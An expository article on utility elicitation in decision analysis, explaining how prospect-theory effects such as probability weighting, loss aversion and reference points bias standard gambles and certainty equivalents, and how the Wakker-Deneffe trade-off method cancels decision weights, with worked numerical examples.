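# Prospect-theory corrections and the trade-off method in utility elicitation

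## What is a utility, and how is it measured with lotteries?

Utility elicitation measures how good or bad a person finds the possible outcomes of a decision, usually through their choices between gambles. Decision analysts use the resulting numbers, called utilities, to calculate which option to recommend, such as whether a patient should have a risky operation or an investor should hold shares. Analysts usually infer utilities by assuming that people choose between gambles by one rule, expected utility. Decades of experiments have shown that people do not, so the utilities are biased. Decision theorists have proposed two remedies. Wakker and Deneffe (1996), in *Eliciting von Neumann-Morgenstern Utilities When Probabilities Are Distorted or Unknown*, introduced the trade-off method, a set of questions from which an analyst can infer utilities without knowing how the person treats probabilities.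 Bleichrodt, Pinto and Wakker (2001), in *Making Descriptive Use of Prospect Theory to Improve the Prescriptive Use*, kept the ordinary questions and corrected the answers with formulas from prospect theory, a psychological account of how people actually choose.

Both remedies aim at a von Neumann–Morgenstern utility. The name honours the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern, who in 1944 derived such numbers from choices between lotteries. A lottery, in this literature, is any option that gives stated outcomes with stated probabilities, and (x, p; y) stands for the lottery that gives x with probability p and y otherwise. Expected utility values it by the average of the two utilities, with the probabilities as weights:

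EU(x, p; y) = p·u(x) + (1 − p)·u(y)

A person who follows the rule takes the option with the highest value. The function u need not be linear in money or years of life. If the first $50 matters more to someone than the next $50, their u rises more slowly as the amount grows, and they will accept a sure amount somewhat below $50 instead of an even chance of $100.

Choices among sure outcomes reveal only how a person ranks them, which is not enough to determine u. Nearly everyone prefers $100 to $40 and $40 to nothing, and the utilities 0, 3 and 4 fit that ranking as well as 0, 1 and 4 do. Suppose a person can swap a sure $40 for an even chance of $100 or nothing. The gamble has an expected utility of 2 under both sets of numbers, so the person should keep the $40 if its utility is 3 and gamble if it is 1. A choice that involves risk is therefore needed to tell the two sets apart. Wakker and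 Deneffe object to asking people to rate each outcome between 0 and 100 instead, because there is no theoretical reason to treat such ratings as the numbers that belong in an expected-utility calculation. Even a person who maximized expected utility perfectly might give ratings that are a nonlinear transformation of u.

The zero and the unit of a utility scale are arbitrary. Multiply every utility by the same positive number, add a constant, and the expected utility of every lottery changes in the same way, so no choice changes. A statement such as "this outcome has a utility of 0.5" therefore means nothing alone, and neither does "this outcome is twice as good as that one". What survives any change of scale is a ratio of differences, such as

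[u($40) − u($0)] / [u($100) − u($0)],

because the constant drops out of each difference and the multiplier cancels in the ratio. Temperature works the same way. A day of 20 °C is not twice as warm as a day of 10 °C, but the rise from 10 to 20 equals the rise from 20 to 30 in Fahrenheit as well as in Celsius. Analysts use the freedom to set the worst outcome at 0 and the best at 1, after which the only open question is where everything else falls in between.

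### Three ways of asking

Take $0 and $100 as the worst and best outcomes, with utilities 0 and 1, and suppose the analyst wants to know u($40).

A certainty-equivalence question fixes a lottery and asks which sure amount is exactly as good. If the person answers that $40 is exactly as good as an even chance of $100 or nothing, then

u($40) = 0.5·u($100) + 0.5·u($0) = 0.5.

The analyst can find more points on the curve by asking more questions. For example, the analyst can ask what sure amount the person values the same as an even chance of $40 or nothing. That amount must have a utility of 0.25. The analyst can keep halving utilities this way until the curve is detailed enough for the decision.

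A probability-equivalence question, which medical researchers call the standard gamble, instead fixes the sure amount at $40. The respondent states what chance p of $100, with nothing otherwise, would be exactly as good. Then u($40) = p, so the answer is itself the utility. In health studies, the sure outcome is typically a period of life in poor health, and the lottery offers full health or death.

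In the lottery-equivalence question, both options are risky. The analyst offers an even chance of $40 or nothing and asks what chance q of winning $100, and otherwise nothing, would be equally good. Under expected utility, 0.5·u($40) = q·u($100), so u($40) = q/0.5. The person who named $40 in the certainty-equivalence question should answer q = 0.25.

All of these equations have the same unknown. If people chose by expected utility, the analyst would get the same value for it from any of the questions, apart from slips of attention.

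### The answers disagree

The type of question affects the measured utility, and researchers had clear evidence of this by the mid-1980s. Hershey and Schoemaker (1985), in *Probability Versus Certainty Equivalence Methods in Utility Measurement*, asked people one type of question and later used their answers to ask the other. For example, a subject who had judged $40 exactly as good as an even chance of $100 would later be asked what chance of $100 was as good as $40. The only consistent answer is one half. They ran four experiments, covering gains and losses and both orders of asking, and found serious inconsistencies in every one. The size of the gap depended on the person's initial attitude to risk and on whether the question concerned gains or losses. Bleichrodt, Abellan-Perpiñan and colleagues (2005), summarizing this work in *Resolving Inconsistencies in Utility Measurement under Risk*,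 report that probability-equivalence questions yield systematically higher utilities than certainty-equivalence questions.

A person can pass this test without following expected utility. Someone who treats a 50% chance as if it were 42% does so both times, and should still answer one half. So a distorted view of probability cannot by itself produce the gap. Hershey and Schoemaker tested several other explanations. Random error can bias the utilities, but it does not produce the pattern they observed. Neither did anchoring, regret or three other psychological effects when they simulated each one separately. A change of viewpoint did fit the pattern. When offered a sure $40, people may come to regard it as already theirs, so that $100 looks like a gain of $60 and $0 like a loss of $40. The lottery had offered only gains, but now it includes a possible loss, which makes people less willing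 to take it.

McCord and de Neufville (1986) raised a different objection in *Lottery Equivalents*, that conventional methods give inconsistent results. Certainty-equivalence questions that use different probabilities produce different utility curves for the same person and the same money. McCord and de Neufville linked this to the certainty effect, the extra appeal that an outcome has when it is sure. To avoid the effect, they proposed the lottery-equivalence question, which offers no sure outcome. They also objected to basing each question on the previous answer, because this carries any early bias forward and can magnify it. Their evidence was thin, since the original experiment had nine subjects and used hypothetical money, according to Andreoni and Sprenger (2010), who revived the format with a larger group in *Uncertainty Equivalents*.

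Such gaps can reverse a recommendation. Suppose u($40) is 0.5 when measured with one question and 0.65 when measured with another. If the person can exchange the $40 for a 60% chance of $100, they should gamble according to the first measurement and keep the $40 according to the second. Expected utility theory gives the analyst no way to decide which measurement to trust.

### A rule for deciding and a description of answering

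Bleichrodt, Pinto and Wakker observe that decision analysis has traditionally used expected utility both prescriptively, to calculate which option is best once the utilities are known, and descriptively, to translate a person's answers into utilities. Rather than give up expected utility altogether, they conclude that someone can accept it for the calculation and reject it for the translation without contradiction.

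The case for the prescriptive job rests largely on independence, the principle that a part shared by two options should not affect which of them is better. People readily break this principle. In *Advances in Prospect Theory*, Tversky and Kahneman (1992) gave 156 money managers at a workshop two choices, with payoffs that depended on how the Dow-Jones index moved by the next day. In the first choice, one option paid $25,000 whatever happened. The other paid $25,000 if the index rose by less than 30 points or fell, nothing if it rose by 30 to 35, and $75,000 if it rose by more than 35. Most of the managers (68%) took the safe $25,000. The second choice was the same, except that both options paid nothing if the index rose by less than 30 points or fell. This time, 77% chose the option with the chance of $75,000. In all, 53% of the managers broke the principle by taking the safe $25,000 in the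 first choice and the chance of $75,000 in the second.

No utility function for money and no set of beliefs about the market can make the pair consistent with expected utility, since the $25,000 at issue appeared in both options and cancels from the comparison. Analysts tend to regard this as the sort of inconsistency from which a client would want to be rescued. Wakker and Deneffe acknowledge that some theorists, the economist Maurice Allais among them, have attacked the rule on normative grounds too, but observed in 1996 that no rival theory was ready for use in giving advice. (Whether the departures really are mistakes remains in dispute.)

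But if the managers do not choose by expected utility when the stake is $25,000, there is no reason to think that a patient does so in a standard gamble. Wakker and Deneffe say that eliciting utilities from clients "is a descriptive activity", so the analyst needs an accurate account of how people answer in order to work back to the utility. The quality of the advice then depends on a psychological theory, even when the advice itself strictly follows expected utility.

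### Prospect theory for lotteries with two outcomes

Most of this work relies on prospect theory, a psychological theory that Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published in 1979 and revised in 1992 as cumulative prospect theory. Unlike expected utility theory, it holds that people judge outcomes against a reference point, respond more strongly to losses than to gains of the same size, and do not weight outcomes by their stated probabilities.

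One set of questions from Tversky and Kahneman's 1992 experiment supports the idea that people judge outcomes against a reference point. Subjects considered an even chance of losing $20 or winning $50, and said how large the win would have to become to make up for the loss growing to $50. Their median answer was $112, so they wanted $62 more on one side to offset $30 on the other. Another question added $70 to every amount, so the lottery began as an even chance of $50 or $120 and its worse outcome fell to $20. This time the median answer was $149, or $29 more to offset the same $30. Because $70 is tiny compared with most people's wealth, a utility function over total wealth could hardly curve enough across that range to explain the difference. The difference makes sense if people treat amounts below zero as losses and give each dollar lost about twice the weight of a dollar gained.

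To write this down, let z be the reference point and let x be the better of the two outcomes. A probability weighting function w turns a stated probability into the weight that it receives in the choice. It rises from w(0) = 0 to w(1) = 1, and it can differ between gains (w+) and losses (w−). The number λ measures loss aversion, the factor by which a loss in utility counts for more than an equal gain. If neither outcome is worse than the reference point, the value of the lottery is

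V(x, p; y) = w+(p)·u(x) + [1 − w+(p)]·u(y).

If x is a gain and y is a loss, the lottery is mixed, and its value is

V(x, p; y) = u(z) + w+(p)·[u(x) − u(z)] − λ·w−(1 − p)·[u(z) − u(y)].

The mixed formula starts with the utility of the reference point, adds the weighted gain, and subtracts the weighted loss multiplied by λ. When both outcomes are losses, the worse one has weight w−(1 − p), the other has the remaining weight, and both are multiplied by λ. If λ = 1 and both weighting functions return the stated probability, every case reduces to expected utility.

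This way of writing the theory follows Bleichrodt and colleagues, who deliberately keep u separate from λ. Tversky and Kahneman had combined the two into a single "value function" that is steeper below zero. Either version works for predicting choices with a fixed reference point. The separation is important for measurement because the analyst wants to remove λ and the weighting functions and use only u in the expected-utility calculation. It relies on the assumption, which Bleichrodt and colleagues state explicitly, that u, λ and the weighting functions all stay the same when the reference point moves.

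z drops out of the all-gain formula, leaving rank-dependent utility, an older theory due to the economist John Quiggin in which the weight of an outcome depends on how it ranks among the others. The better outcome gets weight w+(p) and the worse one gets 1 − w+(p). Weighting each probability separately leads to absurdities. Suppose that a 50% chance always had the weight 0.42. With utility proportional to money, an even chance of $100 or $99 would then be worth about $84, although the lottery never pays less than $99. Ranking avoids this because the weights add up to 1. With more than two gains, the decision weight of an outcome is w+ of the chance of doing at least that well, minus w+ of the chance of doing strictly better.

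Prospect theory and rank-dependent utility differ once losses are involved. *Risk Attitudes and Decision Weights* (Tversky and Wakker, 1995) states that rank-dependent utility is the special case of prospect theory in which w−(p) = 1 − w+(1 − p). Under this condition, if one weighting function is below 0.5 at a probability of one half, the other must be above it. But all 25 people in the 1992 experiment had both below 0.5.

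### The 1992 estimates

For the shape of the weighting functions Tversky and Kahneman proposed a formula with a single parameter:

w(p) = p^γ / [p^γ + (1 − p)^γ]^(1/γ)

With γ = 1 the weight equals the probability. Smaller values bend the curve into an inverted S, steep near 0 and near 1 and flat in the middle. Their median estimates were γ = 0.61 for gains and 0.69 for losses, which give these weights:

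| Stated probability | Weight for a gain, w+ | Weight for a loss, w− |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.06 | 0.04 |
| 10% | 0.19 | 0.17 |
| 50% | 0.42 | 0.45 |
| 90% | 0.71 | 0.77 |
| 99% | 0.91 | 0.95 |

People overweight small probabilities and underweight larger ones, with the crossover somewhere between 30% and 40%. Raising the chance of a gain from 99% to 100% adds 0.09 to its weight, which is the certainty effect. The weighting curve also accounts for a pattern that Tversky and Wakker illustrate with median answers from the same experiment. People valued a 5% chance of winning $100 at $14, well above the average payoff of $5, but valued a 95% chance at only $78. Their attitudes to risk reversed for losses. They would pay $8 to remove a 5% chance of losing $100, but no more than $84 to remove a 95% chance.

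The median estimate of the loss-aversion coefficient λ was 2.25. The fitted value function was a power curve with a median exponent of 0.88, which is close to a straight line. On this account, the curvature of utility therefore explains very little of people's caution towards modest gambles, and most of it comes from decision weights and loss aversion.

These estimates reflect their time and come from only 25 subjects, graduate students at Berkeley and Stanford without training in decision theory. Each was paid a flat $25 for three one-hour sessions of choosing between lotteries and lists of sure amounts on a computer. Individual answers were noisy. When the same lottery came up again in a later session, the two cash values correlated at only 0.55 on average. Tversky and Kahneman trusted the qualitative pattern more than the parameters, because fitting a formula tests the theory and the chosen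 formula together. The median parameters fit simple gains well. They imply that an even chance of $100 is as good as a sure $37, and the students' median answer was $36. The fit is looser for mixed lotteries. The same parameters imply that a possible win must reach about $274 to offset an even chance of losing $100, but the students needed only $202. Still, Bleichrodt and colleagues reported in 2005 that later studies had found comparable values for the weighting parameters.

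Prospect theory takes the reference point as given, and no estimate supplies it. Tversky and Kahneman conceded that they had no formal theory of how people arrive at one. In the choice between a sure $40 and a chance of $100 or nothing, a person who starts from $0 faces only gains, so the all-gain formula applies. A person who starts from $40 faces a mixed lottery, so the formula has to include λ. The analyst gets a probability in either case and has to decide which formula applies.

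## How do probability weighting, loss aversion and reference points distort the measurement?

These distortions are easiest to calculate for an imaginary person whose true utilities are known. Suppose that each dollar between $0 and $100 is worth the same to her, so that on a scale from 0 to 1 the true utility of $x is x/100. She answers questions as prospect theory describes, with the median parameters from 1992 (γ = 0.61 for gains, γ = 0.69 for losses and λ = 2.25). The analyst knows none of this and assumes expected utility. Since her true utility is a straight line, any curve in the analyst's results is an error.

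### Certainty equivalence turns a straight line into a curve

The analyst offers her a chance p of $100, with nothing otherwise, and asks what sure amount would be exactly as good. Assume for now that she regards every outcome as a gain. She names the amount x for which

x/100 = w+(p)·1 + [1 − w+(p)]·0 = w+(p).

For an even chance, the 1992 formula gives the weight as follows:

- 0.5^0.61 = 0.655
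- 0.655 + 0.655 = 1.310
- 1.310^(1/0.61) = 1.558
- w+(0.5) = 0.655 / 1.558 = 0.42

She names $42. The same steps give a weight of 0.19 for a 10% chance, so she names $19. The analyst, who believes that the utility of each answer equals the stated probability, records the numbers in the third column:

| Chance of $100 | Sure amount she names | Utility the analyst records | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|
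| 10% | $19 | 0.10 | 0.19 |
| 25% | $29 | 0.25 | 0.29 |
| 50% | $42 | 0.50 | 0.42 |
| 75% | $57 | 0.75 | 0.57 |
| 90% | $71 | 0.90 | 0.71 |

The recorded curve is convex at the bottom and concave at the top. It rises by about 0.005 per dollar up to $19, by 0.019 per dollar between $29 and $42, and by only 0.003 per dollar above $71, while the true line rises by 0.01 per dollar throughout. The analyst would conclude that she cares little about the first few dollars, a great deal about the middle ones and hardly at all about the last. The analyst would also advise her to choose a sure $45 over an even chance of $100, because the recorded utility of $45 is above 0.5, even though the gamble is better by her true utilities.

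The error also depends on how the analyst finds the intermediate points. Suppose the analyst uses only even chances and halves the utilities step by step. After naming $42, she values an even chance of $42 or nothing at 0.42 × $42, or about $18, and the analyst assigns $18 a utility of 0.25. In the table, however, $29 has the recorded utility of 0.25. The halving procedure gives a curve that lies above the true line everywhere, so the convex stretch at the bottom disappears and she looks like an ordinary cautious investor.

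Probability weighting probably causes some of the curvature in real measurements. *Equal Tails* (2015) tested a certainty-equivalence question designed to counter this distortion by having all the options span the same range of outcomes. The measured value function became less curved.

### Probability equivalence adds loss aversion

The analyst next fixes a sure $50, whose true utility is 0.5, and asks the respondent what chance p of $100 would be just as good. An undistorted answer would be 0.50. If she still sees only gains, she is indifferent when w+(p) = 0.5. At p = 0.65 the two powers are 0.769 and 0.527, their sum is 1.296, and the weight is 0.769/1.530 = 0.50. Probability weighting alone moves her answer from 0.50 to 0.65.

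If she treats the $50 as already hers, the lottery is mixed, with a possible gain of $50 and a possible loss of $50. The indifference becomes

0.5 = 0.5 + w+(p)·(1 − 0.5) − 2.25·w−(1 − p)·(0.5 − 0),

which simplifies to w+(p) = 2.25·w−(1 − p). A 65% chance is no longer enough, because the left side is 0.50 and the right side is 2.25 × 0.36 = 0.81. At 79% the left side is 0.60 and the right side is 2.25 × 0.265, also 0.60. She answers 79%, and the analyst records a utility of 0.79 for an outcome whose true utility is 0.5.

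The effect of weighting changes with the reference point, so it would be wrong to split this error into 0.15 from weighting and 0.14 from loss aversion. With $50 as the reference point and λ = 1, she would answer 53%. At even odds she underweights both the gain and the loss, and the two effects nearly cancel. When the sure amount is her reference point, almost all of the error therefore comes from loss aversion.

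The same calculation for other sure outcomes gives these answers:

| True utility | Weighting only, all outcomes seen as gains | Loss aversion only, starting from the sure outcome | Both, starting from the sure outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.18 | 0.43 | 0.42 |
| 0.50 | 0.65 | 0.69 | 0.79 |
| 0.75 | 0.93 | 0.87 | 0.95 |

Probability weighting alone lowers the measured utility of a poor outcome and raises that of a good one. Bleichrodt (2002) argues in *A new explanation for the difference between time trade-off utilities* that the downward bias matters little in health research, because respondents in standard gambles generally report probabilities well above 0.35, where people underweight them. The usual bias is therefore upward, and it can be serious for a patient. Suppose a chronic illness has a true utility of 0.5, and an operation restores full health 70% of the time and otherwise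 kills. Expected utility favours the operation, 0.7 to 0.5. But if the illness's utility is measured as 0.79, the recommendation is to live with it.

These numbers also reproduce the gap between the two formats. The certainty-equivalence curve records a utility of 0.65 for $50, because $50 is the sure amount she would name as equivalent to a 65% chance. The probability-equivalence question gives the same $50 a utility of 0.79, and the difference comes entirely from the shift in her reference point.

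### The certainty effect

Raising a prize's chance from 99% to 100% adds 0.09 to its weight, a large increase compared with the rest of the curve. A rise from 50% to 51% adds only about 0.005.

McCord and de Neufville's lottery-equivalence question avoids this jump, but a person with the 1992 parameters would still give a distorted answer. The analyst asks her what chance q of $100 is as good as an even chance of $50. She needs w+(q) = 0.42 × 0.5 = 0.21, so q is 0.13, and the analyst records a utility of 0.13/0.5 = 0.26. The error is now large and downward. She overweights a 13% chance, so a small chance of $100 is enough to match the even chance of $50.

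Real respondents do not seem to make errors that large. Bleichrodt and colleagues cite several experiments in which violations of expected utility occurred mainly when one option was riskless. They found no violations in their own comparisons of two risky options, and suggested that their subjects overweighted small probabilities less than people usually do. Andreoni and Sprenger likewise found that expected utility performs well away from certainty but fails near it for about 40% of subjects.

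Andreoni and Sprenger doubt that the weighting function causes the bias. They reject prospect theory's version of it and find that a direct preference for certainty explains their data most simply. The bias would then be simpler. If certainty is worth a bonus of 0.1 to a person with linear utility, she will value an even chance of $100 at $40 and will demand a 60% chance of $100 to give up a sure $50. Both answers would overstate the utility of the sure amount by 0.1, while comparing two lotteries would give the correct value.

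### Which outcome do people start from?

The figure of $42 assumed that she started from $0. If she had started from $100, both options would have been losses, so λ would multiply both sides and cancel. That leaves 100 − x = 100·w−(0.5) = 45, and she would have named $55. If she had started from the sure amount itself, the lottery would have been mixed, with one possible gain and one possible loss. Her answer would then solve 0.42·(100 − x) = 2.25 × 0.45·x, which gives $29. A person with a fixed utility function can therefore give three quite different answers to the same question, depending on her reference point.

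Hershey and Schoemaker proposed an explanation of how people settle on a reference point, which Bleichrodt and colleagues adopted. As a respondent searches for the value that makes two options equally attractive, one option changes and the other stays fixed, and the fixed option is the natural one to compare against. In a probability-equivalence question, the fixed option is the sure outcome. In a certainty-equivalence question, it is the lottery, so the reference point should be one of the lottery's outcomes. Bleichrodt and colleagues assume it is the worst one, which in health questions is death.

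Part of the evidence that people take the worst outcome as their starting point is indirect. People are usually cautious in certainty-equivalence questions, as prospect theory predicts for gains. But starting from the sure amount gives an even more cautious answer ($29) than starting from the worst outcome ($42), so this caution is evidence only against the best outcome as the starting point.

*An Endowment Effect for Risk* (Sprenger, 2010) provides the clearest behavioural evidence that the unchanging option matters. In the main experiment, 136 students in San Diego chose repeatedly between a fixed "Option A" and an "Option B" that changed from row to row. For half of them, Option A was a lottery and Option B a rising sure amount, which is a certainty-equivalence question. For the other half, Option A was a sure amount and Option B a lottery with a rising chance of $30. The instructions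 never mentioned owning or trading anything. Students in the first group were almost neutral towards risk, while those in the second were three to four times as likely to be risk averse. The pattern was the same in a smaller data set of 76 students who each answered both kinds of question. Sprenger also stapled miniature banknotes representing Option A to some of the sheets to strengthen students' attachment to it, but this made virtually no difference.

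However, Sprenger explains the first group's choices with a theory by the economists Botond Kőszegi and Matthew Rabin, in which the reference point can be a whole lottery rather than its worst outcome. Someone who expects an even chance of $100 or nothing and receives $50 instead feels a $50 loss compared with $100 and a $50 gain compared with nothing, which averages to $25 of each. If she keeps the lottery, a quarter of the comparisons set a win of $100 against an expected $0, and another quarter set $0 against an expected $100, so the average is again $25 of gain and $25 of loss. Loss aversion therefore affects both options equally, and she should be willing to swap at $50, the lottery's average payoff.

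Think-aloud evidence, however, suggests that people usually take the guaranteed outcome as their reference point. In *Exploring the reference point in prospect theory*, van Osch, van den Hout and Stiggelbout (2006) asked 45 healthy people to think aloud while answering certainty-equivalence questions about their own survival. A typical question offered a guaranteed number of years, or an even chance of living out their full life expectancy or dying within a week. Two coders looked for remarks that compared one outcome with another. For example, someone who spoke of gaining 24 years if the gamble went well and losing 16 if it did not was using the guaranteed 16 years as the reference point. The guaranteed outcome was the reference point in 61% of such remarks, the gamble's worse outcome in 22% and its better outcome in 17%, though nobody used death within a week.

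Personal goals seemed to explain some of the variation. Respondents talked about finishing a doctorate or raising their children, and 17 of them attached a number of years to a goal. Those numbers accounted for 66% of the variation in the reference points that the researchers separately estimated from the shape of each person's utility curve.

If van Osch and colleagues are right, respondents use the sure outcome as their reference point in both formats. The two questions then lead to the same equation, so prospect theory no longer explains why they yield different utilities. But the study's procedure may have encouraged this result. A computer offered a guaranteed number of years and changed it after every choice, which drew attention to that number. Van Osch and colleagues caution that people who simply state a matching value might think differently. Sprenger's students saw the unchanging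 option on every row. It is reasonable to assume that the sure outcome is the reference point in probability equivalence, but the reference point in certainty equivalence remains unsettled and may depend on how the analyst lays out the question.

### Scale compatibility

People tend to give more weight to whichever attribute matches the response scale, an effect called scale compatibility, which prospect theory does not account for. Bleichrodt traces how this effect works in the time trade-off, a riskless question that health researchers use alongside the standard gamble. Respondents state how many years in full health are as good as, for example, ten years with asthma. If the answer is seven, researchers record a utility of 7/10 = 0.7 for asthma.

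Because the answer is in years, the respondent focuses on years more than on health and becomes reluctant to give up years. She might say eight years instead of seven, which raises the utility from 0.7 to 0.8. Loss aversion also raises the utility if her reference point is the ten years with asthma, because the lost years then count for more than the regained health.

Reversing the question separates loss aversion from scale compatibility. The interviewer now asks how many years with asthma are as good as seven years in full health, and an unbiased person would again say ten. A loss-averse person now starts from full health and needs extra years to make up for losing it. If she says twelve, the utility falls to 7/12 = 0.58. Scale compatibility makes the additional years look more valuable, so fewer are enough. If someone says nine for this reason, the utility rises to 7/9 = 0.78.

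In a standard gamble the respondent answers with a probability, and she may focus on any of three probabilities in the question. If she focuses on the certainty of the sure outcome or on the chance of death, she will demand a better gamble and her answer will rise. If she focuses on the chance of full health, her answer will fall. Bleichrodt therefore does not predict the direction of the bias. The same problem arises in certainty-equivalence questions, where the sure amount and both prizes are in dollars. Unlike probability weighting, which occurs whatever form the answer takes, scale compatibility should disappear when the analyst changes the response scale.

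### Distortions by question format

The time trade-off involves no probabilities, but it has another weakness because dividing seven years by ten assumes that every year is worth the same. If nearer years are worth more, the seven years kept include the most valuable ones, and the true utility exceeds 0.7. If value is proportional to duration raised to the power 0.8, for example, the true utility is 0.7^0.8 ≈ 0.75.

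Researchers long thought that standard gambles yield higher utilities than time trade-offs because people value later years less. Bleichrodt argues that if this were the whole explanation, the standard gamble would always match people's preferences at least as well as the time trade-off, but several studies have found that it matches them less well. He suggests that the time trade-off does better because its upward and downward errors roughly cancel. If so, correcting only for the value of later years could make the results worse.

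van Osch, Wakker and colleagues (2004), in *Correcting biases in standard gamble and time trade-off utilities*, disagree. Utility for years of life was nearly linear on average among their respondents, so the downward error was too small to offset the others. Both arguments assume that people start from the longer life in poor health. Lipman, Brouwer and Attema (2019), in *QALYs without bias*, point out that nobody had studied the reference point in the time trade-off empirically.

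The table shows which way each distortion moves the measured utility. The entries for certainty and lottery equivalence come from the calculations above, and those for the other two formats come from Bleichrodt.

| Question format | Probability weighting | Loss aversion | Scale compatibility | Unequal value of years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certainty equivalence | Up, but down for poor outcomes | None if all outcomes are gains; up if people start from the sure outcome | Unclear | None |
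| Probability equivalence (standard gamble) | Up, but down for poor outcomes | Up | Unclear | None |
| Lottery equivalence | Down in the example above | None if all outcomes are gains | Unclear | None |
| Time trade-off | None | Up | Up | Down |

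## How does the trade-off method recover utility when probabilities are distorted?

In each of the lottery questions so far, the analyst calculates a utility from a single answer, so the weight that the respondent gave to the probability affects the result. In Wakker and Deneffe's trade-off method, the analyst instead compares two answers that contain the same weight.

Suppose a lottery pays a person $100 if a coin lands heads and $64 if it lands tails. A second lottery on the same toss pays only $36 on tails, and the analyst asks how much it would have to pay on heads for her to find the two equally good. She says $144. The analyst then raises the first lottery's heads prize from $100 to $144, keeps both tails prizes the same and asks again. This time she says $196. The steps from $100 to $144 and from $144 to $196 each made up for getting $36 instead of $64 on tails of the same toss, so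 they should be worth the same to her.

The tails amounts serve only to measure the steps on heads. Wakker (2026), in *Suggestions for Presenting Tradeoff-Consistency Preference Conditions*, calls them gauge outcomes. In general form, the procedure is as follows:

1. Choose an event with probability p, two gauge outcomes r and R with r < R, and a starting outcome x0.
2. Find the outcome x1 for which (x1, p; r) is exactly as good as (x0, p; R).
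3. Put x1 in the place of x0, and find the outcome x2 for which (x2, p; r) is exactly as good as (x1, p; R).
4. Continue with x3, x4 and so on until the outcomes cover the range that matters for the decision.

The result is a standard sequence, a series of outcomes equally spaced in utility. After n steps, the analyst sets u(x0) = 0 and u(xn) = 1, which makes u(xj) = j/n. For example, three steps give outcomes with utilities of 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1. The analyst can then draw a curve through these points to estimate the utility of any amount in between.

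In the trade-off method, the analyst fixes the utilities in advance and the respondent supplies the outcomes that have them, whereas a standard gamble is used to find the utility of a given outcome. The analyst can shorten the steps by moving the gauge outcomes closer together, but cannot choose exactly where the sequence will end. The method takes one more question than certainty equivalence to find the same number of utilities, and since each answer feeds into the next question, an early error carries forward.

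### Where the weight cancels

Assume first that the respondent follows expected utility. Her first answer means that

p·u(x1) + (1 − p)·u(r) = p·u(x0) + (1 − p)·u(R).

Collecting the gauge outcomes on the right gives

p·[u(x1) − u(x0)] = (1 − p)·[u(R) − u(r)],

and her second answer gives

p·[u(x2) − u(x1)] = (1 − p)·[u(R) − u(r)].

The right-hand sides are identical, so the left-hand sides are equal too. Dividing them by p leaves u(x2) − u(x1) = u(x1) − u(x0).

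Now suppose that she gives the event some decision weight s, which may be far from p, and gives the remaining weight to the gauge outcome. Her two answers become

s·[u(x1) − u(x0)] = (1 − s)·[u(R) − u(r)]

s·[u(x2) − u(x1)] = (1 − s)·[u(R) − u(r)],

and therefore

s·[u(x2) − u(x1)] = s·[u(x1) − u(x0)].

Dividing both sides by s gives u(x2) − u(x1) = u(x1) − u(x0) again. This holds for any s above zero, so the analyst doesn't have to estimate s, and it can differ between respondents.

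The two weights do not have to add up to 1. If the gauge outcome has a weight t, then t replaces 1 − s in both equations and the rest of the derivation is unchanged. The method therefore works under rank-dependent utility and both versions of prospect theory. Abdellaoui, Barrios and Wakker (2005), in *Reconciling Introspective Utility with Revealed Preference*, add Faruk Gul's theory of disappointment to this list, because it gives the same formula for lotteries with two gains.

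The effect of scale compatibility might also cancel out. Someone who fills in an amount on heads probably pays too much attention to heads. Wakker and Deneffe argue that this exaggerates the weight of heads equally in every question, so it changes the amounts without changing their spacing in utility. The argument fails if the exaggeration changes from question to question.

### An example with a curved utility function

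Let the true utility of $x be √x. The gauge outcomes of $36 and $64 then have utilities of 6 and 8, and the starting outcome of $100 has a utility of 10. For someone who follows expected utility and considers an even chance, the first answer solves

0.5·(√x1 − 10) = 0.5·(8 − 6),

so √x1 = 12 and x1 = $144. Each later step adds another 2 to the utility.

A second person has the same utility function but gives an even chance of the better outcome a weight of 0.42, as in the 1992 estimates. Her first answer solves

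0.42·(√x1 − 10) = 0.58·(8 − 6),

so √x1 = 12.76 and x1 is about $163. Each of her steps adds 2.76.

| Outcome | Weight 0.5: amount | Weight 0.5: true utility | Weight 0.42: amount | Weight 0.42: true utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x0 | $100 | 10 | $100 | 10 |
| x1 | $144 | 12 | $163 | 12.76 |
| x2 | $196 | 14 | $241 | 15.52 |
| x3 | $256 | 16 | $334 | 18.29 |

The second person asks for more money because heads carries less weight for her, but her sequence is just as evenly spaced in utility. If $100 has a utility of 0 and $334 has a utility of 1, the analyst assigns 1/3 to $163. This is correct, since (12.76 − 10)/(18.29 − 10) = 1/3.

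The second person would say that an even chance of $334 or $100 is as good as about $182. Taken at face value, this certainty-equivalence answer again gives too high a utility, but the analyst can combine it with the standard sequence to measure her decision weight. Because $182 lies about a quarter of the way from $163 to $241, a straight line between those points puts its utility at 0.41. On a scale from 0 to 1, this is also the weight she gives to the better outcome. The estimate is slightly below the true 0.42 only because the straight line leaves out the curvature between the two points. *Decision-Principles to Justify Carnap's Updating Method* (Wakker, 2013) describes this two-stage procedure and cites two experiments from 2000 that used it to measure decision weights.

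The dollar amounts also show the shape of the utility function without curve fitting. The first person's steps grow from $44 to $52 to $60, which means that each extra dollar adds less utility than the one before. Wakker and Deneffe give similar tests for particular families of functions. For example, if multiplying a standard sequence by a constant always yields another standard sequence, utility is a power function or a logarithm. The square root passes this test: multiplying $100, $144 and $196 by four gives $400, $576 and $784, whose square roots, 20, 24 and 28, are equally spaced.

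### What keeps the weight constant

The cancellation works only if s is the same number in every question, so the analyst must use the same event throughout, and the respondent must not change her mind about how likely it is.

Under rank-dependent utility and prospect theory, an event's weight depends on the rank of its outcome, so the gauge outcomes must both lie below the whole sequence or both lie above it. In the example they lie below, so heads always gives the better outcome and has a weight of 0.42. An analyst who wants to start the sequence at $0 can't put the gauge outcomes below it without using losses, but can put them above it. With gauge outcomes of $144 and $256, the second person would name about $8, $34 and $76. Heads then gives the worse outcome, so its weight is 0.58 in every question.

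Suppose the analyst overlooks this condition and starts at $144 with gauge outcomes of $100 and $225. In the first question heads brings the worse outcome of one lottery ($144 against $225) and the better outcome of the other. The second person's answer solves

0.42·√x1 + 0.58·10 = 0.58·12 + 0.42·15,

which gives about $315. From then on heads brings the better outcome of both lotteries, and her next answer is $608. The first step adds 5.8 to her utility and the second adds 6.9, but the analyst records them as equal.

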